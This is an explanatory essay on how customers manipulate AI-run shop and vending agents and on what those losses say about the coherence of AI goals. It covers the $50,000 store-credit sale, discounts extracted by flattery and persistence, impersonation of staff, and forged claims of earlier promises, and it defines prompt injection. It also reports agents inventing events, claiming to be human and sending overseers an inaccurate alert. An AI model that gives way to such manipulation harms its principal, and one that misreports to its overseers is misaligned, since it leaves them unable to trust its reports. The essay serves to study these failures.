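# How customers and trading partners exploit AI shop and marketplace agents, and what this shows about coherence

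## How AI shop agents work and how customers exploit them

An AI shop agent is a language model that runs a small retail business. It picks the stock, sets prices, orders from suppliers and answers customers in chat. In 2025 one such agent, running an office vending machine, sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Moments later it let the customer pay the $1,000 out of that credit.

Andon Labs published the exchange in its *Safety Report August 2025*. The company studies AI safety by letting agents run real businesses, and by then it had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Their combined lifetime sales were a little over $14,000, and the agent had signed away more than three times that amount. It did so during a "Happy Hour" it had launched, when everything cost $1. After someone questioned the finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance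 and cancelled Happy Hour orders, which probably prevented most of the loss.

Such shops spread from the office to AI-run stores and cafes within a year, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs opened a waitlist in September 2026 for outsiders who want to use the software behind its own businesses.

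### From a customer's message to a sale

A language model on its own turns one text into another and keeps nothing between calls. A developer makes it an agent by running it in a loop. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an early simulation of a vending business, used a basic loop in which the model calls tools repeatedly, each time with the earlier results in its input. The scaffold is everything around the model that makes this possible (instructions, tools, memory, rules, other model calls).

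Suppose a customer asks for a discount on a case of sparkling water. The loop then runs roughly like this:

1. The scaffold puts together a text for the model: the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, then the recent history, then the new message. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, the system prompt told the model that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.
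2. The model writes a reply or a tool call. A tool call names an action and its details: search the web for the wholesale price, look something up in the notes, change a price, place an order, create a payment link.
3. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the history.
4. The model receives the longer text and continues, until it answers the customer or ends its turn.

More recent systems extend this design. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), one agent runs 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days with 18 tools. Each morning the scaffold gives it a short report on cash, stock and sales. The agent looks up any other information it needs, acts, and closes the day. The simulator calculates what customers bought only after the day is closed.

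The basic loop doesn't check whether a deal is good. The model decides whether to look up what an item cost before quoting a price, unless the scaffold forces it to. Operators therefore tend to have a person approve transactions before the agent spends real money. Andon Labs, for example, required human approval for the final step of every purchase.

### Memory, and why two calls can disagree

A model call can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window, and a busy shop's history soon exceeds it. Backlund and Petersson gave each call the last 30,000 tokens of history (a token is a word or a piece of one) and dropped the rest. Older information can still reach the model through compaction or note-taking. Compaction replaces a long history with a summary so that the agent can continue, but the summary loses some details. Note-taking, which Anthropic describes in its developer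 documentation, means writing to storage outside the context window. AutoVend uses both methods. Its conversation continues from day to day, and its notebook survives each compaction.

A note helps only if the agent reads it at the right moment. In the Vending-Bench runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, wrote a long summary every day and never retrieved one. In 2026, Luna, an agent that manages a real store in San Francisco for Andon Labs, similarly wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules.

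Small context windows probably don't explain all of this. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between an agent's failures and the moment its window filled up. In one AutoVend run, the agent tried to send out four lots of four units when the warehouse held only three units, saw the orders fail, and sent the three units to a single site. Five days later it placed the same four impossible orders and fixed them the same way, so correcting the mistake the first time had not changed its plan for the following week.

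Most AI-run shops make many model calls, and some run several agents at once. Such a system is a composite agent, meaning that its behaviour results from all those calls and their scaffold. Some of the calls may belong to a supervising agent, which sets targets for another agent or approves its decisions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* report on the shop's second phase (2025) describes a supervising agent, titled CEO, that ran on the same model as the shopkeeper.

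"The shop agreed to the discount" is therefore shorthand, and it can hide disagreement inside the shop. Two model calls may work from different texts. In Vending-Bench, the main agent hands physical jobs such as restocking to a sub-agent and has to ask it afterwards what it did. Andon Labs runs oversight agents that watch the shopkeepers for misbehaviour, but it shows them only a few messages at a time to save money, so they often cannot tell whether a shopkeeper's statement is true. In the credit sale, the agent's alert to Andon Labs described the customer's $1,000 as a major injection of cash, although the agent had let the customer pay that sum in credit. The call that wrote the alert may have lacked the earlier exchange or misread it; the published excerpts are consistent with both.

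A model can make different decisions from identical text, because models usually pick their words partly at random. Shi and colleagues ran each model three times from the same start in the same simulated world. For one model, Kimi K3, final net assets averaged about 92,000 yuan, with a standard deviation of about 42,000. That is a large spread for one model under one set of instructions, but it overstates the randomness of any single choice, because early differences in what the agent did also changed what customers bought.

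### What counts as exploitation

An agent acts for a principal, the person or company whose money is at stake. The counterparty, the other side of the deal, exploits the agent by getting it to accept a deal that leaves the principal worse off than refusing would. The principal's reservation price is the worst price at which a deal is still no worse than refusing. A seller with reservation price *r* loses *r* − *p* by accepting a lower price *p*, and a buyer loses *p* − *r* by paying a higher one.

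Suppose a shop paid $60 for a metal cube, and a second customer will buy it for $80. The reservation price is $80. If the first customer talks the agent down to $70, the books show a profit of $10, but the principal is $10 worse off than if the agent had refused. Now suppose that nobody else wants the cube and the supplier will take it back for $40. The reservation price falls to $40, and because the $60 is spent either way, a sale at $45 is sensible even though the books show a loss of $15.

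The same reasoning applies to the store credit. Andon Labs put the loss at $49,000, which counts the credit at face value. The shop's actual loss would depend on what it paid for the goods customers claimed with the credit. If those goods cost the shop 60 cents per dollar of credit, honouring all $50,000 would cost $30,000. Assuming the $1,000 was paid in cash, the loss would be $29,000. The sale would be no worse than a refusal only if the goods cost the shop two cents or less per dollar of credit.

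Many shop losses involve no exploitation. Luna's store opened with $100,000 and had $60,000 left about five months later, according to an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot. Nobody had cheated the store, but the report describes an empty shop that stocked little people wanted and earned far less than the model cost to run. AutoVend has no dishonest parties, yet four of its five agents finished behind a simple rule-based stock-control program. The fifth, GPT-6.1 Sol, beat the program by almost half. One agent ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for a month, when 2,158 were already in the warehouse. Losses like these don't show whether an agent is easy to cheat.

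Profit is the natural standard for judging the agents' deals, because their instructions set it as the goal. There is some room for argument, though, about what the principal wants. Andon Labs placed its machines among people who enjoy tricking AI systems and valued their attempts as free safety testing, so a silly giveaway may have been worth its price to the company.

### Who exploits the agents, and by what means

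Customers did most of the exploiting in the early shops, partly because they had the easiest access. Anyone in the office could message the agent, and Andon Labs usually saw several attempts to fool each deployment every day. Suppliers can exploit an agent by overcharging it or by taking its money and not delivering. The first office shop was a poor test of this because Andon Labs itself played the wholesaler. Rival agents are a newer kind of counterparty. Shi and colleagues mention a successor to Vending-Bench with an "Arena" where several agents compete, each running one machine, and a competitor may gain from another agent's bad deals.

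The simplest way to exploit an agent is to ask, flatter, complain or appeal to fairness until it gives way. In *Project Vend*, a short commentary on Anthropic's first report, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that gullibility was the first problem to come to mind. Operators mostly blame sycophancy, a trained tendency to agree with and please whoever the agent is talking to. Andon Labs found sycophancy in all its agents, some of which gave discounts against explicit instructions. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made its shopkeeper act like "a friend who just wants to be nice."

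That diagnosis is plausible, but it comes from operators reading their own logs, and neither company compared the agents with a model trained differently. Andon Labs did find some support for it, since reminding an agent of the profit goal often put the agent back on track for a while. The goal had been in the instructions all along, so the agent seems to have given it too little weight against a stream of friendly requests. The credit sale also fits this explanation. A customer had asked the agent to put a trust score and a business score in every message, and Andon Labs judged that the agent was working far harder on the scores than on profit. Sycophancy can't explain everything, because an agent that quotes a price without knowing the cost may sell at a loss even to an honest customer.

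Deception with false documents or identities works differently, because it gives the agent wrong facts. Andon Labs' Slack integration once showed agents only the sender's display name. Some users copied an employee's profile and got an agent to agree to resell MacBooks for $5 each, but the human check on purchases stopped the order. The model couldn't tell the real employee from the copy by name alone, and that problem should be fixed in the scaffold, but the agent should still have treated the $5 price as a warning sign.

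Prompt injection means planting text in material an agent reads, such as a supplier's e-mail or a product page, to get the agent to treat it as an instruction. It can work because the model receives the operator's instructions and a stranger's words as parts of one long text, and has only labels and its training to tell which parts carry authority. A customer's request for a discount is not prompt injection, because the agent is supposed to read it and may refuse it. A chat message that pretends to come from the operator is harder to classify, because it combines a false identity with a planted instruction.

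### The question about consistent goals

Some people who worry about AI risk expect capable systems to pursue goals consistently. They argue partly that an agent with inconsistent preferences is open to a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that leaves it with what it started with and less money. Training and competition should then favour systems that can't be exploited this way. They worry that a system with consistent goals that differ from ours would be hard to stop.

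People can talk some AI shop agents into giving away their stock. In the best-known case, Wall Street Journal journalists got an agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its inventory, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Such agents look like counterexamples to coherence because they do not seem to pursue profit, or anything else, very consistently.

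It is harder to say whether the agent lacks coherence, meaning consistency among its choices. An agent that consistently put customers' approval first would also give away its stock. A deceived agent may choose well given what it was told. Because the shop is a composite agent, each call might be reasonable on its own even if the calls undermine one another. Repairs are also hard to interpret, because a rule that blocks sales below cost will stop many giveaways whether or not it changes the system's goals.

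Operators and journalists have published anecdotal accounts of real shops, including one that Anthropic rebuilt after its early losses. Researchers have also measured how agents behave in simulated markets, bargaining games and year-long business simulations, where they can vary one condition at a time. Fewer researchers have tested directly, without a shop setting, whether a model's choices are consistent with one another.

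## What incoherence means, and when a loss is evidence of it

It takes at least two choices to show that an agent's preferences conflict, so a single sale can be foolish but not incoherent. The money pump is the standard way to show what such a conflict can cost.

### The money pump

Suppose an agent is choosing one of three drinks to fill a free slot in a vending machine. It prefers apple juice (A) to bitter lemon (B), bitter lemon to cola (C), and cola to apple juice, and it will pay a dollar to swap a drink for one it prefers. It starts with a case of apple juice and $100. A supplier who has worked out these preferences makes three offers, and the agent accepts them all.

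| Offer | The agent gives | The agent gets | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple juice and $1 | cola | $99 |
| 2 | cola and $1 | bitter lemon | $98 |
| 3 | bitter lemon and $1 | apple juice | $97 |

The agent now has the apple juice it started with and $3 less. Its tastes haven't changed, so the supplier can repeat the trades, and after 33 rounds the agent has $1 left. No scoring of the drinks fits these choices, because apple juice would have to score higher than bitter lemon, bitter lemon higher than cola, and cola higher than apple juice.

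The example goes back to *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), which credits Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with the idea. Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when the salaries are $500 apart and the higher salary when they are $1,000 apart. His preferences therefore form a cycle, and the department head keeps charging him $25 to switch to the job he prefers. Mr. S. has a sensible reason for each preference, so he is a better warning than an agent with odd tastes in drinks. A shop agent could have the same problem if it chose the faster supplier when two prices were close and the cheaper one when they were far apart.

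In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) traces the name "money pump" to a 1965 paper. He doubts that Davidson and colleagues meant to show that Mr. S. pays for something he could have kept for free. They may have meant only that Mr. S. has no good choice, because whichever post he takes, he prefers another.

An older, related argument concerns beliefs. In an essay written in 1926 and published in 1931, the philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out that people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Suppose an agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a delivery arrives on Friday, and also 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The agent spends $1.20 on the two tickets and collects $1 either way.

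Gustafsson concedes that the simple pump works only on an agent that considers one offer at a time. An agent that knows all three offers in advance can reason backwards. Once it holds bitter lemon, it will pay to get apple juice back, so accepting the second offer means ending with apple juice and $97, while refusing it means keeping the cola and $99. The agent prefers the cola, so it stops after one swap, having paid a dollar for a drink it wanted.

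*Money-Pump Arguments* contains a version that also works against this agent. The supplier announces the whole plan at the start. The agent can pay $1 now to keep its apple juice and hear no more offers. If it declines, the supplier will offer to swap the apple juice for bitter lemon at no charge. If it declines that too, the supplier will offer to swap the apple juice for cola, also at no charge. The agent knows it would accept the cola, so refusing the bitter lemon would leave it with cola. It prefers bitter lemon to cola, so it would take the bitter lemon. But it would rather keep the apple juice and lose $1 than end up with bitter lemon, so it pays at the start to keep the drink it already had, even though it knows every offer that would follow.

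The question post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Gustafsson doesn't let the agent avoid this by making a plan and keeping to it. He assumes that only the options still open should affect a choice, and the post takes this to mean that the agent has no memory. That reading is slightly too strong, since the agent may remember everything as long as the memory doesn't change what it wants. Gustafsson defends his assumption by arguing that a missed chance to keep the apple juice is a sunk cost, so it gives the agent no reason to turn down a swap it now prefers.

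He may be right about what is rational, but a real agent may resist a money pump and still have cyclic preferences. For example, a shop agent with a log of past trades might refuse the third swap, which would defeat the supplier's scheme without changing the agent's preferences.

### When the shop has several parts

Davidson and colleagues suggested treating preferences as lasting dispositions, and allowed that firms, families and countries could have them as well as people. In a composite agent, how the parts combine their decisions matters as much as what each part prefers.

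Take three model calls that vote on every trade. Each has a perfectly consistent ranking of the drinks.

| | Ranking, best first | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Call 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Call 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A | B | C |

The majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785, and Gustafsson lists it among the ordinary sources of cyclic preferences. The supplier can now use the original money pump on the shop, leaving it with the same juice and $3 less. All three calls rate this outcome as worse for the shop, yet checking each call separately would reveal no fault. A single call can produce the same cycle if it compares options on three criteria, such as margin, popularity and shelf life, and picks whichever option wins on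 two.

Real shops seldom take votes. More often, whichever call receives a message decides, and this can go wrong with only two rankings. An example from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, discussed by Gustafsson, shows how. Suppose one call ranks bitter lemon first, then apple juice, then apple juice less a dollar. Another ranks apple juice first, then apple juice less a dollar, then bitter lemon. The shop starts with apple juice, and the first call swaps it for bitter lemon at no charge. The second call handles the next message and pays a dollar to swap back. The shop now has apple juice less a dollar, which both calls rank below the apple juice it started with.

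Gustafsson objects that the example depends on an agent that never looks ahead. The objection is fair if the agent is a single rational mind, but two model calls that can't see each other's work will behave just like an agent that never looks ahead.

A shop can prevent such loops by requiring every part to approve every trade. A loop that returned the shop to the same stock with less money would leave every part worse off. Each part would therefore lose from at least one trade, and would refuse it. John Wentworth developed this idea in the essay *Why Subagents?*, where a subagent is a part with goals of its own. According to Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?*, he argued that a market of traders can be impossible to exploit even though no single set of goals describes it, and that any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences can be seen as a committee of subagents.

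Letting each part of a shop agent veto trades makes the agent's preferences incomplete. When the parts disagree about whether apple juice is better than bitter lemon, the agent keeps whichever it has. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would swap if offered the other drink plus a dollar. The shop agent still refuses, because a dollar isn't enough to overcome one part's objection.

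It also refuses some gains. Suppose one part cares only about profit and the other only about customer ratings. A first deal would bring $10 of profit but lose one rating point, so the ratings part vetoes it. A later deal would cost $4 but add three rating points, so the profit part vetoes that. If the shop had accepted both, it would have gained $6 and two rating points, leaving both parts better off. Wentworth and David Lorell later came to doubt that capable parts would keep refusing such deals. The parts could commit in advance to accept deals that hurt one of them now, as long as other deals made up for the loss over time.

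A shop with a clerk and a supervising agent, such as Anthropic's, may make decisions by veto or by following whichever agent answers first, depending on its scaffold. If the vetoes work, nobody can money-pump the shop, but it still may not have a single set of goals.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Some writers on AI safety have concluded from money pumps that any agent capable enough to avoid such losses must act as if it maximised expected utility. That is, it must act as if it gave every outcome a number, multiplied each number by the outcome's probability, and chose the action with the highest total.

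In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) gives the example of Alice, who has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing. This happens because she gave four apples for each orange she bought but accepted only two or three for each one she sold. Yudkowsky claims that, in general, people who avoid defeating themselves like this can be described as valuing things at consistent rates. His argument doesn't determine what those rates should be. He also grants that in complicated problems perfect coherence usually takes too much computation.

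Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so describing an agent in terms of utility rules nothing out. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates this with a creature that twitches on the ground. If a utility function assigns 1 to whatever twitch the creature makes at each moment of its history and 0 to everything else, the creature maximises it perfectly. An airline that sells someone a flight to Paris and a flight home hasn't money-pumped them, because they may have wanted the visit. By the same reasoning, the vending agent may have wanted to own cola, then bitter lemon, then apple juice, and thought the experience worth $3.

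The usual reply is to fix in advance what counts as an outcome. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) does this by considering only what the agent values about the state of things at one final time. The order in which the agent owned the drinks then doesn't count, and the outcome is the same stock and less money. Gustafsson answers the same objection by treating two outcomes as the same when it would be irrational to care about the difference between them.

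Coherence is easier to judge in a shop, because the principal has already named profit as the goal. An observer can treat the shop's money and stock at the end of the day as the outcome. An agent that fails this test is incoherent as a pursuer of profit, but it might still be pursuing another goal consistently.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenges the conclusion on different grounds. He denies that anyone has proved the claim AI safety writers rely on, that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies (ones that are worse than another it could have followed) unless it behaves as an expected utility maximiser. The best-known theorem in the area, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions, which Thornley lists as completeness, transitivity,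 independence and continuity. The theorem doesn't mention losing money, so a separate argument has to show that an agent that breaks one of the conditions will lose money as a result.

Thornley thinks the argument fails for completeness, the condition that, for any two options, an agent must either prefer one or be exactly indifferent between them. The committee with vetoes breaks this condition and is safe from the pump. A single agent with gaps in its preferences can also protect itself, by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. In Rabinowicz's example, this policy would stop the second swap, because the shop had given up plain apple juice one step earlier. The policy requires the shop to keep and consult a record of what it has turned down.

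In a comment on *There are no coherence theorems*, one reader calls the title plainly wrong and asks for a more compelling case against completeness. The disagreement is partly about what "coherence theorem" means. Yudkowsky's description is loose enough to cover many existing theorems, since he says only that avoiding a given kind of self-defeat goes with a given kind of consistency.

Gustafsson and Thornley disagree about whether an agent's past refusals should bind its present choice. The money-pump argument for completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* depends on Gustafsson's view that they shouldn't, while Thornley's policy makes them bind. For an operator deciding what to build, Thornley's policy is better, because a record of past refusals that prevents sure losses is worth having whether or not an ideally rational agent would need one.

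Grace says the losses from incoherence will push real systems towards coherence, though perhaps only weakly. An agent may notice that it is wasting money and revise its own preferences, its makers may revise them, or more coherent rivals may displace it.

Her example is an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for no more than it first got for $5. An observer could make up a preference that would make these choices consistent. But if the assistant actually wants its user to have both the gym and the money, and just weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change.

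Grace replies to Shah that coherence depends on what goes on inside a system as well as on its behaviour. She imagines two couples in parked cars. The first couple is happy to sit there. The second is stuck because one partner wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea. The cars look alike from outside, but the second car is likely to move once the couple settles the conflict.

Grace says nobody knows how strong this push is, and she observes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) claims only "non-zero pressure", and only on systems that already have goals to some degree. For shop agents, the pressure comes mostly from operators who see losses in the accounts. An operator can respond by removing the conflict in the agent's preferences or, often more cheaply, by blocking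 the trades that exploit it.

### Six causes of a bad deal, and how to tell them apart

All these arguments start from incoherence and conclude that a loss is possible. Inferring incoherence from a loss is a mistake unless the other causes have been ruled out.

Suppose a customer talks a shop agent into selling a case of sparkling water for $15 when another customer would have paid $30. The principal is $15 worse off. At least six things could explain the sale. Three of them, cyclic preferences, shifting preferences and disagreement among the system's parts, are forms of incoherence because the system makes conflicting choices from the same facts and the same possible outcomes. Three others, a false belief, a different goal and poor bargaining, can cost the principal just as much without conflicting choices.

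Replaying the sale with one thing changed can separate them. A model's answers vary from run to run, so each version needs many repeats.

An investigator can test for cyclic preferences by offering the agent three options two at a time, in fresh conversations with the same wording. The options might be $15 in cash, a box of crisps, and keeping the water for the next customer. A cycle in one pass proves little, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles, so an agent that tossed a coin for each pair would produce one a quarter of the time. If the cycle persists over many repeats, the investigator can offer the swaps at a dollar each and see whether the agent pays. Researchers have also tested language models on paired choices outside a shop setting.

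Preferences that shift with wording or time need a different comparison, between responses to the same deal worded differently or offered at different times. An agent that refuses "$15 for a $30 case" but accepts "half off" has responded differently to the same offer. So has an agent that refuses a deal in the morning and accepts it in the afternoon, after forty friendly messages. If an agent pays a dollar to swap apple juice for bitter lemon on Monday and another dollar to swap back on Tuesday, it loses $2 without a three-way cycle.

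Philosophers disagree about whether a shift in preferences over time is irrational. Davidson and colleagues would not have called Mr. S. irrational if he had changed his mind halfway through, and they were willing to treat the same thing at two times as two alternatives. That is reasonable for a person, who may change his mind as he likes, but a shop agent acts for a principal whose goal has stayed the same.

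Grace also gives the example of a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. The creature isn't in conflict with itself, but if its owner turns down a red ball at $13 and it then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together have done worse than they could have. Such a shift counts against the shop's coherence unless a new instruction or fact explains it, such as a heat wave that raises the price of water.

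An investigator can test whether the parts disagree by giving each one the same full text and asking separately for its ranking. If each part is consistent but the rankings differ, the conflict comes from how the shop combines them. If the rankings agree, the parts had the same preferences all along, and one of them lacked information. That is a fault in the scaffold, and better records may fix it without changing those preferences.

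A false belief is the easiest cause to test for. Suppose the customer showed the agent a forged note in which the operator approved half-price sales. The investigator replays the conversation with the note marked as a forgery. If the agent now refuses, it was choosing sensibly based on bad information. Gustafsson excludes such cases from money-pump arguments, since being exploited by someone who knows more "need not be a sign of irrationality." An agent that believes every forged note is too trusting, which should worry its operator, but the fault lies in how it weighs evidence. Beliefs can also be incoherent with one another, as with the two delivery tickets, and the investigator has to ask about both tickets to find that out.

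An agent may understand the facts perfectly and still give the water away because it cares more about pleasing customers than about profit. Gustafsson notes that losing money freely isn't irrational if one doesn't prefer to have more of it.

The test here is whether the agent pays the same price each time for the same amount of what it wants. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he spends a million dollars to save one life and turns down a chance to save another for less, he could have saved more lives by moving the money. Similarly, a shop agent that gives up $15 to please one customer but refuses to give up $5 to please another just as much is inconsistent, even if its goal is to please customers. It could have pleased the second customer instead and kept $10.

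The investigator has to estimate the price from some sales and then use it to predict others, because a goal invented after the fact can be made to fit any set of sales. If the predictions hold, the agent is coherent but has the wrong goal for its principal.

The last cause is weak bargaining or miscalculation. An agent that sells the water for $31 to someone who would have paid $45 has bargained badly, but nobody exploited it, because it still got more than its reservation price of $30. Another agent may sell for $15 because it misread the cost or left the other buyer's offer out of its calculation. This agent can be hard to tell from an incoherent one, since bad arithmetic will also make it contradict itself from one sale to the next. To tell them apart, the investigator can work out the final cash and stock for each option, show the agent the figures, and ask it to choose. If the contradictions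 disappear and it picks the profitable option every time, it had the right goal and got the arithmetic wrong.

The sale of $50,000 in store credit was a one-way giveaway, so it didn't bring the shop back to where it started, as a money pump would. Replays could help narrow down the cause. In one, the agent would be told how much cash the shop had before the sale and would have after it, in case it had the facts or the arithmetic wrong. Another would leave out the scores a customer had asked for, in case the agent was pursuing those instead of profit. A third would present the same offer in plain terms at the start of a new conversation, to see whether the wording had made the difference.

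## Case reports from the first office shops

The companies that ran the first office shops published stories and chat excerpts, but no replays that would distinguish between the six causes of a bad deal. Their accounts still make some explanations more likely than others.

### Anthropic's shop in spring 2025

The first phase of Project Vend lasted about a month. Anthropic's chart of the shop's value runs from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. The shop was a small refrigerator in the company's San Francisco office, with baskets stacked on top and an iPad for payment. A single agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop using the model Claude Sonnet 3.7.

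The agent could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and chat with customers on Slack. Anthropic told it it could sell more unusual goods as well as snacks and drinks. It also had an e-mail tool for ordering stock and for hiring people from Andon Labs, at an hourly fee, to fill the shelves. The tool couldn't send real e-mails, and Andon Labs played the wholesalers without telling the agent.

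Anthropic showed the shop's net value only as a chart, but two news sites gave figures. Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly* reports that the shop started with $1,000 and ended with less than $800, and ITC.ua reports a final value of $770. By these figures, the shop lost roughly a fifth of its money.

According to Anthropic, the steepest drop came when the agent bought many metal cubes and then priced them below cost. Lewis-Kraus reports in *What Is Claude?* that a sale of tungsten cubes cut the shop's net worth by 17% in one day in April. If the shop was still worth about $1,000 that morning, it lost about $170 that day, which would be most of the month's loss.

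### Cheap cubes and a refused $100

An employee jokingly asked the shop for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and colleagues started asking for them too. The agent quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, and some quotes were too low to cover that cost.

If the agent hadn't bought a cube yet, selling it below full cost left the principal worse off than refusing the order. Once the cubes were in the fridge, a cheap sale left the principal worse off only if another customer would have paid more. That was likely, since Lewis-Kraus heard that cubes ended up on almost all the desks. Anthropic thought the cubes could have earned a large profit.

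Miscalculation is the simplest explanation, because the agent was guessing at a number it could have looked up. Anthropic also describes the agent as very eager to serve customers who were enthusiastic about cubes, which suggests it put pleasing them ahead of profit. If the agent was only guessing, it should raise its prices once it can see its costs, but if it mainly wants to please, it may keep them low. Anthropic later made many changes, including letting the agent always see what it had paid for its stock.

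Another customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online in the US for $15. The agent could have made $85 before shipping and labour. It replied that it would keep the request "in mind for future inventory decisions."

The agent turned down a good deal here, so nobody exploited it. But the refusal is hard to explain if the agent simply wanted to please people, because saying yes would have pleased this customer and made money. The agent didn't ignore special requests in general, since it quickly found two suppliers when someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk. It may have refused because it hadn't checked the price of Irn-Bru, or because it took the offer as a joke.

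The agent also charged $3 for a can of Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and it kept that price after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price in response to high demand only once during the month, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. These decisions seem to reflect poor business judgment more than excessive generosity.

### Discounts after the quote

Customers persuaded the agent over Slack to issue many discount codes. Other customers then cited those discounts to get the agent to lower prices it had already quoted them. The agent also gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

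A discount after the quote can turn a profit into a loss. Suppose a cube costs $80 and the agent quotes $100. A 25% discount brings the price to $75, which is $5 below cost. To break even after that discount, the agent would have had to quote at least a third more than cost, or about $107. It couldn't plan for this if it didn't know that the customer would ask for a discount later.

Many sellers start high and expect to come down, so lowering a price during a conversation isn't inconsistent in itself. The agent would be inconsistent if it accepted $75 after haggling but would have refused $75 as an opening offer. Anthropic didn't report such a comparison.

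The accounts differ on where the codes came from. Anthropic describes the agent issuing codes under pressure, while Lewis-Kraus writes that employees made codes up and that one of them got 100% off. Both could have happened, but the causes differ. An agent that honours an invented code is mistaken about what it promised, whereas one that issues a code because someone keeps asking gives the discount away knowingly.

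The clearest example of a false belief appears in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous behaviour, said that one of his staff had tricked the agent out of $200 by claiming that it had already committed to a discount. CBS News reported that such scams were common in the shop's early days.

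The agent was poorly equipped to check a claim like that. Its full history was too long for its context window, and its notes were sometimes wrong. It also formed false beliefs without any customer deceiving it. On 1 April, after a day of insisting that it was a human who wore a blazer, it recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

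Persistence seems to have mattered too. In *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Andon Labs' founders recalled that tricks that took one or two messages usually failed, though one customer got a free bag of chips by claiming to be very poor and to have lost his food stamps. But when someone built up a story over ten or more messages, Axel Backlund said, the agent always ended up accepting it.

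That could mean the agent's preferences shifted under pressure. But the customers were telling it a story as well as repeatedly pressing it, so it may just have formed a false belief gradually. An investigator could test this by putting the whole story in a single opening message and seeing whether the agent still gave in.

### The discount that came back

One employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when, by the employee's estimate, "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees." The agent called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would simplify its pricing and get rid of discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

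The discount may not have cost the shop much. If 99% of sales are at 25% off and the rest are at full price, the shop takes in about 75% of its list prices. It could have raised every list price by a third, kept the discount, and still collected about the original list prices. The agent's reversal is more interesting. It accepted an argument and acted on it, then went back to the old policy, and Anthropic mentions no new fact to explain this.

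This is the best candidate in the early reports for preferences that shift over time, but two other explanations are hard to rule out. One is that the agent forgot. If the announcement had dropped out of the context window and the agent didn't look it up in its notes, the later model calls reversed a decision that wasn't in their input. That would be a fault in the shop's memory, and Anthropic says learning and memory were substantial problems in this phase.

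The other explanation is that the agent wanted to agree with whoever was talking to it. It agreed with one employee who argued against discounts, then with the next, who wanted one. On this reading, its policy changed while its goal stayed the same. The agent's warm reply to its critic fits this explanation, but the Irn-Bru refusal doesn't, so a wish to agree can't account for everything the agent did that month.

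### Happy Hour, step by step

Andon Labs' safety report of August 2025 is broader than Anthropic's. It covers seven machines that had used six models and served more than 500 people, who had spent about $28 each on average. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly helped them.

The Happy Hour agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Its $1 price covered even special orders. When a customer asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck was on the menu, the agent added one to an order that already included three tungsten cubes, and gave a new total of $14. The sale of store credit went through four stages:

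1. A customer saw nothing in stock that he wanted and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1.
2. A second customer asked for 1,000 of those credits for $1,000. The agent took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been a fair exchange.
3. The customer told it to do the maths properly. The agent multiplied $50 by 1,000 and agreed to sell $50,000 of credit for $1,000.
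4. The customer asked to pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The agent subtracted it, along with $13 for his other orders, and confirmed that he had $48,987 left.

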